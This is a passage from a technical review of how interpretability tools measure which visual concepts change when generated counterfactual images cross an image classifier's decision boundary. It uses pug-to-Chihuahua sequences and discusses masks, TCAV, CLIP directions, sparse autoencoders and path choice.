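Wehrheim and colleagues also argue that averaging over many generated images reduces the effect of imprecise masks. Averaging over 100 independent images makes errors that vary randomly between images about ten times smaller, but it does not reduce an error that affects every pug in the same way, such as a consistent failure to find folded ears.

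A direct check would take little work. Someone could hand-label a few frames from the start, the boundary and the end of several sequences, preferably without knowing each frame's position. Plotting the difference between the hand-labeled and predicted areas would show whether E(t) changes, and whether it changes most near the boundary.

### The curves for pugs and Border Collies

In the main paper, Wehrheim and colleagues plotted curves for two image sequences, one starting from a pug and one from a Border Collie, that both moved towards the Chihuahua class. In the pug sequence, the area of the ears increased continuously, while their luminance levelled off after the decision boundary. In the Border Collie sequence, the luminance of the head, eyes and body increased around the boundary.

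The changes are as expected, since Chihuahuas have larger ears than pugs and are often paler than black-and-white Border Collies. The three rising curves for the Border Collie may all reflect a single change, such as a paler coat or brighter lighting overall. The curve for the eyes needs the most caution because eyes cover few pixels, and a mask that includes some of the surrounding fur will brighten when the fur does.

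In the supplement, Wehrheim and colleagues add curves for two more sequences and report that single features mostly changed smoothly across the boundary, but sometimes a feature changed drastically or its curve had a kink close to the boundary. They repeated the analysis for fungi and birds. In the bird curves, several measures of the leg show a kink near the boundary. These measures all come from the same mask, and a bird's leg is thin, so if the network misses part of the leg in one frame, several curves could bend at once. The masks for the frames on either side of the kink would show whether this happened.

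For two fungus sequences, Wehrheim and colleagues concluded that the classifier seemed highly robust to changes in area, whereas small changes in entropy were enough to change the predicted class. The curves show only that area changed without a switch in the predicted class, and that entropy had changed only a little when the switch came. Many other features changed in the same frames, so the curves alone cannot show which feature caused the switch.

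Each of these curves comes from a single starting image. Wehrheim and colleagues combined 100 example images when they studied single units in R, and their remark about averaging fits that analysis. They give no average curve for the path from pug to Chihuahua and no range across pugs, so it is unknown how often ear luminance levels off after the boundary.

The sequences should be lined up at the boundary before they are averaged, because different pugs can cross it at different positions, perhaps one at t = 0.4 and another at t = 0.7. Averaging by position on the path could produce a gentle slope even if every individual curve changed sharply at its crossing.

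### Comparison with Grad-CAM and image distances

Wehrheim and colleagues compared their curves with existing image distances and Grad-CAM heat maps. The distances, mean squared pixel error (MSE) and LPIPS, rose smoothly across the boundary, but each gives only one number for the whole image. Because MSE averages over all pixels, a slight change in a large background can outweigh a large change in the ears.

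The advantage of the concept curves is that they measure ears separately from legs, and area separately from brightness. They don't show a sudden visual change that the other measures missed. Most of the curves are also smooth, as expected when the generator's code changes in equal steps.

Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions supporting a class score, gave a less specific result. Wehrheim and colleagues note that it may emphasise properties that are harder to interpret, such as background features. They count this as a weakness, but it may be useful. If the classifier partly relies on the sofa behind the Chihuahua, a heat map can reveal this, but the concept curves can't because none of the nine dog labels covers the background.

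Grad-CAM uses the classifier's scores to produce its heat map, whereas a concept curve uses them only to locate the decision boundary. A part that is bright in the heat map and changes steadily in the concept curve is a good candidate for a further test.

### Reading a curve over 20 steps

Suppose a sequence has 20 equal steps and the classifier's answer switches during the twelfth. The ears grow from 600 to 1,200 pixels over the sequence, and 20 of the 600 added pixels appear in the twelfth step. Steady growth would add 30 pixels, or 5 per cent of the total increase, in every step. The twelfth step adds only 3.3 per cent, so the ears do not change faster at the boundary.

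They may not change more slowly there either, because the shortfall is only 10 pixels. Two round ears with a combined area of about 940 pixels have outlines totaling about 150 pixels in length, so moving the mask's edge by one pixel along a fifteenth of that length would produce the difference.

The table adds two more invented curves from the same sequence. Luminance is on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

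| Measure | Start | End | Change in the 11 steps before the switch | Change in the boundary step | Change in the 8 steps after | Boundary step's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear area (pixels) | 600 | 1,200 | 340 | 20 | 240 | 3.3% |
| Ear luminance | 60 | 110 | 44 | 4 | 2 | 8% |
| Leg area (pixels) | 900 | 930 | 4 | 24 | 2 | 80% |

The total change measures how much the last dog differs from the first. The ears doubled in size on this path, so ear size may be worth testing. But 240 of the 600 pixels appeared after the classifier had switched, so they cannot have contributed to the switch. The total also depends on where the sequence ends, because the ears may keep growing further into the target class.

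*CounterFlow* (2026) uses flow matching to turn an image into a counterfactual and tracks the classifier's prediction at each step. In most of the examples shown, the prediction switches early, and the rest of the path makes the image a more plausible member of its new class. Most of the total change in a concept could therefore come after the switch, so it is better to report the change up to the boundary separately. For the ears, that change is between 340 and 360 pixels.

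The change in the boundary step shows whether the concept changes unusually fast where the classifier's answer switches. That step's share of the total change is hard to interpret without the number of steps, because even growth would give 5 per cent per step over 20 steps but 2.5 per cent over 40. The neighbouring steps are also needed for comparison. Ear luminance has a share of 8 per cent, above the 5 per cent for even growth, but it rose by 4 in the boundary step and by an average of 4 in each step before it. The share is high only because luminance hardly rises afterwards.

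Leg area has by far the largest share, at 80 per cent, and its normalised curve would show a large jump at the boundary. But in pixels the jump is less than 3 per cent of the legs' area, which a small error in the mask's border could produce. Some jumps are also likely to be coincidences, because if the largest step in each of the 45 curves fell at random among the 20 steps, two or three would fall at the boundary. A jump is more convincing if it is large in the original units, remains after the masks are checked and appears in other dogs too.

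The absence of a jump does not rule a concept out, since the answer can switch while the ears grow at a constant rate.

Levelling off means that the concept changes much less after some point. In the table, ear luminance rises by 4 per step before the boundary and by 0.25 per step after it. The ears may have reached the colour that the generator usually gives to Chihuahuas. Other measures may level off because of their scale. Eccentricity, for example, cannot exceed 1, so it can rise very little for an ear that is already long and thin.

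The real pug's ear luminance levels off once the classifier switches to Chihuahua. With a linear link, the generator's code keeps moving at the same pace after the boundary, so the flattening must arise when the generator turns codes into pictures or when the software measures them. It is therefore not a sign that the classifier had enough evidence after the switch. Comparing many pugs would show whether ears usually stop brightening at the switch or whether this pug's just happened to.

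## Which kinds of concepts can be isolated

Software can count the pixels in an ear because an ear has an outline. A classifier may depend just as much on fur type, age and apparent gender, which can't be outlined. The table groups concepts by what is needed to measure them.

| Kind of concept | Examples | What the measurement needs | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible part | Ears, legs, a bird's beak, a mushroom's cap | A segmentation mask | The border of the mask |
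| Attribute of a part | Ear colour, leg shape, snout angle | A mask and a formula | The mask, or the scale of the formula |
| Whole-image change | Position, rotation, zoom | Matching points in two images | Wrong or missing matches |
| Concept without an outline | Fur type, apparent gender, age, type of scene | Example images, words, a trained descriptor or human judges | No outline to check the result against |

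The background belongs in two rows, one for its area and one for the type of scene. Its area is everything outside the dog, but an outline doesn't show whether the scene is a campsite or a snowfield.

### Finding parts by name

The segmentation network that Wehrheim and colleagues trained finds only the nine dog parts they labelled. Anyone who later suspects that a collar matters has to label collars and retrain the network.

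Newer segmentation models accept the name of a part instead. Meta's Segment Anything Model 3, described in *SAM 3* (2025), takes a short noun phrase, an example image or both, and returns a mask and a separate ID for every matching object. Meta built a dataset with 4 million distinct concept labels for it and reports twice the accuracy of earlier systems on this task. The model could also label a sofa or a patch of grass, which the nine dog labels leave out. It also tracks objects through video, so it might follow the left ear separately from the right if the image sequence is supplied as a video.

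The word "ear" then means whatever the segmentation model learned from its training data. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) explains that performance now depends on how well the model aligns words with visual concepts. Average performance over millions of concepts is weak evidence of how well the model finds the ears of a dog halfway between two breeds, so a few hand-labelled frames are still necessary. Tracking may also carry a mistake from one frame to the next. Running the sequence backwards would help to reveal this. If the measured ear area in the twelfth frame, for example, depends on the direction, the tracker is causing part of the measured change in ear area across the sequence.

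### Matching two images without labels

Wehrheim and colleagues also used PUMP, an existing program that needs no labels, to find points in two images that show the same thing, such as the tip of the same ear. PUMP compares small regions of the two images, gives more weight to matches that are consistent with neighbouring ones, and matches each point to at most one point in the other image.

The procedure runs PUMP twice. The first round of matches serves to fit an affine transformation, which moves a point p to

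p′ = A · p + b

The four numbers in A rotate, stretch or skew the image, and the two numbers in b shift it. Applying this transformation to the second image lines it up with the first. The second round of matching then finds the remaining movements, and the software draws them as a field of small arrows.

Suppose the tip of an ear lies 50 pixels above the centre of the first image. In the second image the whole dog is 10 per cent larger and its ear has also lengthened, so the tip lies 60 pixels above the centre. Undoing the enlargement brings the tip back to 54.5 pixels, which leaves an arrow of 4.5 pixels. Without the alignment the arrow would be 10 pixels long, and more than half of that length would come from the dog being larger.

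For a whole sequence, Wehrheim and colleagues start with the last frame, align it to the one before, and work back to the first. Neighbouring frames look alike, which should make matching easier, though small errors could add up over many alignments.

The transformation itself measures whole-image changes. In the supplement by Wehrheim and colleagues, raising the activation of unit 278 in R tended to move the dog towards the lower right, while units 300 and 1312 had no consistent effect on its position. Moving the dog would not change the area of its ears, so the area curve would not show the shift.

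The arrows show only movement. An ear that darkens without moving produces no arrow, and a tongue that appears halfway through has no counterpart in the first frame. An affine transformation can't fully undo the effect of the head turning towards the camera, so the arrows that remain may look like a change in the shape of the snout. Someone also has to decide which part the arrows belong to.

### Whether one part can change alone

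To see whether the classifier's units separate the parts, Wehrheim and colleagues changed one unit of R at a time, between the lowest and highest values they had observed for it. They generated the pictures and measured how much each part changed. They then summarised the changes with a measure of sparsity:

s = (√k − L1/L2) / (√k − 1)

Here k is the number of measurements, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. With nine labels, √k is 3. The table contains worked examples with invented changes.

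| Changes in the nine labels | L1 | L2 | Sparsity s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in one label, none elsewhere | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 in all nine labels | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 in one label, 4 in another | 7 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Ears gain 100, head loses 100 | 200 | 141 | 0.79 |
| Ears gain 100, the other eight change by 5 each | 140 | 101 | 0.81 |

In the fourth row, the ears have grown over part of the head, so two labels change and the score falls well below 1. In the last row, small errors in the other masks have a similar effect.

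The formula ignores the overall size of the changes, so 0.03 and 0.04 also give 0.8. A unit that barely affects the picture can score highly because one mask changes slightly. As with the normalised curves, it also matters whether changes are measured in pixels or percentages, because the part that changes most by one measure may not change most by the other.

For each of the 2,048 units, Wehrheim and colleagues took the median change in each label over 100 images. The median keeps a few unusual images from dominating the result, but it would also hide a unit that lengthened the ears of only 40 dogs in 100. Most units changed several parts at once. A few had very high sparsity and changed mainly the legs, the eyes or the ears, and the number of these units varied between breeds.

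They also drew a map that places units with similar effects on area close together. Units that mainly changed the snout, ears or head overlapped on this map, but those for legs and body did not. Labelling could partly explain the overlap between ears and head, as in the fourth row of the table. Shared borders can't be the whole explanation, because legs also border the body and compete with it for pixels, yet their units didn't overlap.

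### One ear unit or many

In the main paper, Wehrheim and colleagues describe the representation of legs and ears in the sparsest units as highly disentangled, meaning that such a unit changes one feature without changing the others. They are more cautious in the supplement, where they report that the units' effects on each measurement roughly follow a bell curve and conclude that several units may together represent one feature.

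Both statements can be true because they rest on different measures. The main paper scores each unit by how few parts it changes. The supplement also uses the formula to score each part by how few units change it. Suppose 1,024 of the 2,048 units each lengthen the ears slightly and alter nothing else. Each of these units scores 1, but the ears score only 0.30 because so many units affect them.

On this second measure, the tongue was sparse and the head was spread over many units. The tongue may score high on sparsity partly because many dogs keep their mouths closed, so only units that open the mouth can change the tongue's area.

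The bell curve also makes it risky to call the unit with the largest effect "the ear unit". Some unit will always have the largest effect, and if the effects of 2,048 units followed a bell curve exactly, five or six would lie more than three standard deviations from the average. Testing the top unit on new dogs would show whether its effect is stable, but not whether the classifier stores ears only there.

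Attributes of the same part can sometimes be isolated too. The unit with the largest effect on the entropy of the head made the head's colour much smoother but hardly changed its luminance. Other units ranked high for their effect on both colour and luminance. In classifiers trained on faces, single units changed features related to gender, and in fungi, one unit changed cap size in several species.

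Wehrheim and colleagues then passed the altered pictures back through the classifier. They called a unit class-relevant if it changed the probability of the original class by more than 0.15 on average. Some units met this threshold for only one breed, and a few met it for several. The unit relevant to the most breeds altered recognisable features such as colour or snout length, and could change the predicted class. The Border Collie was the exception, as its probability hardly changed.

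That robustness may be due more to the starting point than to the features. If the Border Collies started further from the boundary, where the softmax function flattens the probability, the same change in logits would change the probability much less. Comparing changes in logits would be fairer.

### Concepts defined by example images

For a concept without an outline, such as curly fur, one can collect pictures that show it. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method from 2018, turns such a collection into a direction in the classifier's activations. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) describes the steps. One gathers pictures of curly fur and a set of random pictures, and records the activations of both sets in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets.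 The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to this classifier's dividing plane and points towards the curly fur pictures.

The next step measures how a small move along v would affect a class:

S(x) = (gradient of the class score at x) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. A score of 0.9 for poodles would mean that a slight move towards "curly" raises the classifier's poodle score for 90% of poodle images. To rule out chance, researchers repeat the procedure with random collections of images in place of the curly one and compare the scores.

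In R, the TCAV score carries little information. The gradient of the Chihuahua logit there is w(Chihuahua) for every image, so S is the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1. The size of w(Chihuahua) · v still matters, but the score is useful only in earlier layers, where the gradient differs between images.

With probabilities in place of logits, S does vary in R. For two classes it equals

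p(1 − p) · [w(Chihuahua) − w(pug)] · v

where p is the probability of Chihuahua. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.018 at a logit difference of 4, some fourteen times smaller. Any concept that affects the difference between the breeds will therefore appear to matter most at the boundary. In a simulation with 2,000 points and three classes, Janik and Sankaran found that the sensitivity to a learned feature varied most near the decision boundaries. They suggest using this to find images near a boundary. It would be a mistake to read such a peak as a sign that the concept itself changes there.

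The direction also depends on which images the researcher chooses. In *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, Kim, Oh and colleagues drew two random sets of 30 images from the same "stripe" collection. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.73, an angle of about 43 degrees. The researchers found similar disagreement across 170 concepts, and rankings of concept importance correlated poorly between the two draws.

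A collection of pictures chosen to show one concept can also contain a second. Pictures chosen for "green" often show grass, and pictures of grass are mostly green. When Kim and colleagues used an earlier method of this type to find what separated a green apple from a strawberry, it gave "grass" a large score, although the picture contained no grass.

Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that someone can exploit this dependence. They altered only the example pictures for a concept, not the classifier or the images it classified, and changed each pixel by at most about 3 per cent of the brightness range. They chose the changes so that pictures of corgis produced activations like those of honeycomb textures. In the TCAV results, "corgi" then appeared to be an important concept for recognising honeycombs. They also made "scaly" seem much less important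 for recognising snakes.

Sabotage is unlikely in research on dog ears, but Brown and Kvinge found that random noise in the example pictures also shifted the scores, so blurry or badly compressed examples might do so too. Anyone using such a direction should at least recompute it from several different collections of examples and report the spread.

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, tried to find better directions by using examples near the border between two concepts. The method selects pairs of activations near this border, one from each concept, and computes the direction from one to the other. It then searches for a single vector that aligns as closely as possible with all these directions. Walker tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept. In almost all cases, moving along the new vector raised the target digit's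 logit more than moving along an ordinary concept activation vector.

This method looks for the boundary between concepts, which can differ from the boundary between classes. The difference is easy to miss in Walker's experiment because the concepts were also the network's classes. For dogs, the method would look for the boundary between long-eared and short-eared animals, which may run in a very different direction from the boundary between Chihuahuas and pugs. Ear length is a matter of degree, so someone would have to decide where "long" begins. A single vector can represent the boundary well only if the boundary runs in roughly the same direction everywhere.

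### Concepts defined by words

Collecting pictures becomes unnecessary if a model already connects words with images. CLIP is such a model. It learned from captioned pictures to give an image and its description similar codes. Kim and colleagues' method, CounTEX, obtains the direction for "striped" by subtracting two codes:

v(striped) = code("A photo of striped object") − code("A photo of object")

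The wording depends on the type of concept, with "made of" for a material, "containing" for a part, and "on" for a scene.

CounTEX uses a small neural network to convert the classifier's activations into a CLIP code, adds a weighted mixture of concept directions and converts the result back. It adjusts the weights until the classifier predicts the target class, while penalties keep the weights small and the code close to its original value. The final weights are the concepts' importance scores. When the prediction was changed from polar bear to grizzly bear, for instance, "brown" had a high positive weight and "white" a strongly negative one.

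Rewording the phrases hardly changed the rankings, which is a clear improvement on collections of pictures. However, the conversion loses information. For ResNet-50, the normalised error was about 0.22 when converting into CLIP's space and 0.23 when converting back. Two random images of the same class differ by 0.68 and 0.77 on these scales, so the conversion preserves much more than the class, but it is far from exact and could lose a small difference in ear shape.

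Kim and colleagues also tested whether the scores ranked the right concepts highest, using a collection of 50 animal species with a list of attributes for each. For ResNet-50, an attribute found only in the target species ranked above one found only in the original species 73 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the earlier method and 50 per cent for guessing. However, the list records how the animals differ, and the classifier might tell them apart by something else, so a method could describe the classifier correctly and still score lower.

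Words also work better for some concepts than for others. A pug already has ears, so "containing ears" doesn't describe the change towards a Chihuahua. A more specific phrase, such as "long ears" or "upright ears", would be needed, and it would help only if CLIP can distinguish the two.

De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, take the meaning of concept words from the model under study. Their method applies to vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They ask the model, for example, which word best describes an object's colour, then calculate how a small change in the image's representation would alter the score of each possible answer. Averaging the results over a few images gives a direction for each colour, such as "yellow" or "red", without any labels.

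One experiment tested how cleanly these directions separate concepts in Qwen3-VL-4B. It moved the representation along a direction just far enough to change the intended answer in 40 per cent of cases, then tested the model on unrelated properties. For a broad set of attributes, with 16 positive and 16 negative examples of each, the model's name for the object changed in 4.7 per cent of cases, compared with 16.8 per cent for directions from an ordinary linear classifier. Concepts therefore overlap somewhat with either method, but part of the overlap comes from how the direction was found. For open questions about attributes such as colour and shape, the simplified calculation matched the model's own answer only about one time in three. ResNet-50 can't answer questions, so the method would need adapting before it could measure pugs there.

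### Scores from trained descriptors

A third approach trains a separate model to recognise each concept, then compares its output before and after the change. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, did this for photographs of celebrities that come with 40 labels, such as "wearing lipstick" and "wavy hair". The score for a concept a is

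score(a) = [g(x′) − g(x)] / range

where g is the trained descriptor, x the original image and x′ its counterfactual. The range is 1 for yes-or-no concepts. If the descriptor gives the original a probability of 0.9 for lipstick and the counterfactual 0.2, the score is −0.7.

The descriptors were fitted to the generator's latent codes instead of the pictures to save computation, using 10,000 images. The scores were then averaged over 100 counterfactuals for each of three classifiers. Make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the features that most distinguished faces classified as young, attractive or female.

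The scores miss any concept that has no label. In one counterfactual for the gender classifier, the hair became visibly shorter, but the 40 labels don't include hair length, so no score measured it. "Wavy hair", the closest label, appeared among the top features. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that waviness mattered, although hair length may have changed most.

Correlated labels could mislead in the same way. If most people wearing lipstick in the training photographs also have long hair, the lipstick descriptor may partly respond to hair. One could test for this by painting lipstick on a face, leaving the hair alone and seeing which scores change.

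### Features that nobody names in advance

Sparse autoencoders avoid the need for a list. Such a network receives a classifier's activations r and rewrites them as a long list of features z, most of them zero. One common form is

z = max(0, E · r + e)

r ≈ D · z + d

Training adjusts the network's tables E and D and constants e and d to reproduce r accurately while using few features at a time. Each column of D is a direction in the activations. Someone looks at the images that activate it most strongly and names it, for example, "upright ears".

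This could reveal a concept that nobody had thought to measure, such as hair length in the celebrity photographs. But De Senneville and colleagues point out that the training is often unstable, so the features can differ from one run to the next. They also note that naming the features takes additional work and that changing them gives only limited control over a model's behaviour. A name that fits the top twenty images may not fit images that activate the feature more weakly, which may well include the frames between a pug and a Chihuahua.

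### How the measuring tool shapes the curve

These tools can also determine whether a concept curve looks straight, abrupt or kinked. Along a straight path in R, a concept direction v gives

v · (r + t · Δr) = v · r + t · (v · Δr)

This is a straight line in t for every concept and every dog, so a plot of "curliness" can't level off after the boundary, whatever happens in the pictures. A yes-or-no descriptor passes the same kind of sum through a logistic function, which flattens both ends of the curve. A sparse autoencoder sets negative values to zero, which adds a kink. The table shows all three for one invented path on which the underlying sum rises evenly from −4 to 4.

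| Position on the path | Concept direction | Yes-or-no descriptor | Sparse autoencoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 4 |

If the classifier's answer switches at 0.5, the feature seems to grow steadily in the second column, change rapidly at the boundary in the third and first appear there in the fourth. The activations are the same in all three. For descriptors, plotting the sum before the logistic function removes the artificial flattening. For directions and autoencoder features, it helps to run each generated frame through the classifier and measure its actual activations, since these need not lie on a straight line.

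De Senneville and colleagues did a similar experiment that didn't involve a classifier's decision. They drew three sequences of 11 images. In one, a colour changed from yellow through orange to red. In another, a line grew into a rectangle and then a square, and in the third, a standing man tilted until he lay flat. They ran every image through the vision-language model and projected the image's representation onto the directions for the concepts at either end of its sequence.

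The points moved gradually from one concept to the other, roughly along a straight line. Each point came from a real image, not a formula for the path, so this result was not built in. It suggests that such models represent intermediate colours and shapes as intermediate, instead of jumping from one word to the next. But each sequence changed only one property of a simple drawing. When a pug turns into a Chihuahua, its ears, coat and build change together, and there is no known correct intermediate value for "Chihuahua fur".

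### Asking physicians what changed

In medicine, specialists may be best able to name a difference. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. They used a generator to alter pictures of skin until a classifier changed its answer. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the medically meaningful differences.

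Dermatologists use some of the differences themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the mark. Others should not affect the diagnosis, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A list of lesion parts would have missed those last two. Asking people works well for discovering concepts because they can describe something no one thought to label.

It is less suited to measuring them. Two physicians may use different words for the same change, or notice the pigment and overlook a slight shift in colour. They also see only the finished pictures. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether such a picture reflects the classifier's boundary, the generator's tendencies or a side effect of the search.

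Once a physician has named a difference, software can often measure it. It could measure colour balance without a mask, using the ratio of average red to average blue in each frame. Skin texture is harder to measure because hair, lighting and focus also affect it, and it would probably need a trained descriptor that dermatologists had checked.

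## How the result depends on the path, the classifier and the generator

The ear curve for the pug comes from a single search on one picture, with one classifier and one generator. A different random start, a retrained classifier or a different generator might make the ears grow by a different amount or stop growing at a different point. Researchers have tried some of these variations, but they have mostly compared how easily the prediction changes or how many units a shift involves. They have seldom compared how a named part, such as the ears, changes.

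### Different starts lead to different directions

The search for a shift in R gives the same result every time if the random start is the same, but Wehrheim and colleagues found various directions when they changed the start.

The loss they minimise suggests why. Apart from the identity term, each step of the search adds a multiple of the same push, so the final shift is the random start plus a longer or shorter stretch of that push. Nothing removes the start. Random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other and to the push, so the cosine similarity between two final shifts is roughly

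a² / (a² + b²)

where a is the length of the accumulated push and b is the length of the random start. If the push is twice as long as the start, the similarity is 0.8 and the two shifts are about 37 degrees apart. If both have the same length, the angle is 60 degrees.

The pictures may differ less than this. Some changes in R don't change the code that the linking network produces, and the identity term counteracts the parts of the start that change the code's direction. Averaging the concept curves from ten starts should also reduce the random contribution to about a third, leaving mainly the common push's effect on the dog.

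Wehrheim and colleagues measured the sparsity of the shift over ten starts for each pair of their five dog breeds. A high score means that a few units in R account for most of the shift. The scores varied between pairs, and the shift from Chihuahua to pug was less sparse than some others. Two shifts can have the same sparsity but involve entirely different units, so similar scores wouldn't show that the ears grew in all ten sequences. Plotting ear area for each start would show whether they did.

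Reversing the direction of travel is another easy check. The push from Chihuahua to pug is w(pug) − 0.6 · w(Chihuahua), which isn't the exact opposite of the push from pug to Chihuahua. If the two lists of weights have equal length and are at right angles, the return path is about 28 degrees off the reverse of the outward path. If a concept changes greatly in one direction and hardly at all in the other, its curve may therefore be a result of the search.

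### Straight and curved paths

Wehrheim and colleagues place their frames along a straight line, which can cross regions without data. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, showed that paths found by ordinary gradient descent in the latent space can also enter such regions. Their artificial dataset was a wavy sheet of points in three dimensions with a hole in the middle, and some paths went through the hole. For dogs, such a hole might lie between folded and upright ears, where the generator had few training examples and may produce ears that no dog has.

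Their remedy is to measure distance in the latent space by what happens to the output. In Riemannian geometry, the length of a small step can depend on where one takes it. Pegios and colleagues use a generator that produces both an average output μ and an uncertainty σ for every code. The squared length of a small step d is then

|Jμ · d|² + |Jσ · d|²

Jμ and Jσ are tables of the rates at which μ and σ change as the code changes. The first term is large where a small step changes the output a great deal. By design, σ grows steeply away from the codes of the training data, so the second term is large where a step would enter an empty region. The search favours steps that lower the loss while keeping both terms small, so it tends to go around empty regions.

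The tests of this idea used tables of personal data, not images. On census records, after 150 steps without further constraints, ordinary gradient descent ended at an average distance of 0.41 from the nearest training record, compared with 0.05 for the Riemannian search. Gradient descent had changed the prediction in 99 per cent of cases and the Riemannian search in 97 per cent. After 50 steps the figures were 99 and 70 per cent, so the Riemannian search followed a more realistic path but needed more steps.

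Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, extended this approach to StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. They argue that the earlier measures of length fail for images. Distances between pixels match human perception poorly, and distances between an ordinary classifier's activations inherit its weakness to adversarial changes. A path can then stay among realistic images and still end at one whose label has changed without any meaningful change in the picture. They instead measure distance with vision networks that resist adversarial changes. For a path of T steps, they minimise

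E = (T/2) · sum over steps i and layers k of |h(k, i+1) − h(k, i)|² / N(k)

where h(k, i) is the list of activations in layer k for frame i, and N(k) is the number of activations in that layer.

The procedure starts with a straight path from the original image to an arbitrary example of the target class. It first bends the path to lower E while keeping both ends fixed. It then lets the far end move and adds a classification loss to keep that end in the target class. Periodically, it finds the frame on the path closest to the original that is already in the target class, and makes that frame the new end. Zaher and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones on three image datasets.

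Minimising E also spreads the change in the picture evenly over the frames, because for a given total change, equal steps have the smallest sum of squares. Steps of 1, 1 and 8 units, for example, have squares that add up to 66, while three equal steps with the same total give about 33. Ears that pop up within one step of a straight path would therefore rise gradually on the curved one, even if the dog passes through the same stages. A concept curve without a kink on such a path is thus weak evidence that the ears change smoothly at the boundary.

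The path also depends on which Chihuahua is the first end point, because that dog may have unusually large ears. It depends too on the vision networks used to measure distance, which are separate from the classifier under study. Measuring the ears along a straight path and a curved path between the same two pictures would show how much the choice of path matters. If the ears double in size along both, the doubling comes from the end points, and only where it happens along the path is uncertain.

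### Retraining the classifier

Gemou and colleagues tested how much the route to a different prediction depends on the classifier. They took networks that others had already trained, froze everything up to the representation space and trained only a new last layer, the classifier head. They then searched from each image's activations r for a nearby point with a different prediction. The target was the class with the second-highest logit. Each step moved r in the direction that raises the target logit:

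next r = P[r + η · (gradient of the target logit)]

Here η is the step size, and P moves any point farther than τ from the start back to distance τ. The search stopped when it reached the step limit or the predicted class changed.

They related the outcome to the two distances mentioned earlier. The distance to the boundary is approximately

|gap(r)| / (|gradient of the gap| + ε)

where the gap is the difference between the top two logits and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The distance to known examples is

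s(r) = distance from r to its k-th nearest example of the target class

Together, these distances were much better than accuracy at predicting which images would change class and how far their activations had to move. Values of k from 5 to 50 gave similar results.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer differed in accuracy by only 0.01, but the share of images whose prediction the search could flip differed by 65 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the same two architectures again differed in accuracy by 0.01, and the share of images the search could flip differed by 27 points.

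Some of these differences may arise because activations are scaled differently in each network. Gemou and colleagues used the same radius τ and step size η for every model on a dataset, but a distance of 1 may be large relative to one network's activations and small relative to another's. When they varied the search settings, the ranking of models stayed broadly stable, and step size and radius mattered more than the choice of optimiser. However, changing the radius for all models at once doesn't put their activations on a common scale.

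The experiments with a fixed network avoid this difficulty because all the heads work on the same activations. Gemou and colleagues retrained the head several times, changing only its random starting weights. The table gives the largest differences they found between heads.

| Images | Frozen network | Range in accuracy | Range in share of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
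| Handwritten digits | Vision transformer | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays | Vision transformer | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Simple shapes | ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Even here, the size of the weights may affect the result. With a linear head, the gradient of the target logit is w(target), so the search follows a straight line and each step covers a distance of η · |w(target)|. If the weights are smaller, the search travels less far in the same number of steps and may run out of steps before it reaches the boundary. Reporting the distance to the boundary alongside the flips, as Gemou and colleagues do, helps to separate the two effects.

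They measured flips, not concept curves, and generated no pictures. Their results show that a boundary can move relative to the images while accuracy stays almost the same, which is enough to change how one reads a curve. The results don't show that ears would grow differently under another classifier.

In the earlier invented sequence of 20 steps, ear luminance levelled off when the classifier's answer switched during the twelfth step. If a retrained head switched during the eighth step instead, the pictures and the luminance curve would be the same, but the ears would go on brightening for four steps after the switch. Their growth in area before the switch would also fall from 340 pixels to about 216, if they grew evenly. So "luminance levels off after the boundary" can be true of one head and false of another that is equally accurate.

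Repeating the experiment in two ways would separate the possible effects. Labelling the existing frames with several retrained heads would show how far the boundary moves. Running the search again for each head would show whether the pictures also change, since new weights produce a new push. Neither test requires a new linking network, because R stays the same. Gemou and colleagues needed only minutes to train most heads once they had stored the activations.

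Retraining the whole of ResNet-50 is a more demanding test. A unit in the new network, such as unit 278, would have no fixed relation to the unit with the same number in the old one, so the two couldn't be compared, and someone would have to fit a new linking network. Ear area in pixels would still be comparable, which is an advantage of measuring concepts in the picture.

### Where the sequence stops

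Even with a single classifier, the amount of change depends on how far the sequence runs. A search that stops just past the learned boundary may produce a digit that the classifier labels a 6 but lacks the key features of one, so the method in *LeapFactual* continues further into the target class. Similarly, if a classifier switches to Chihuahua too early, the last frame could show a dog that most people would still call a pug.

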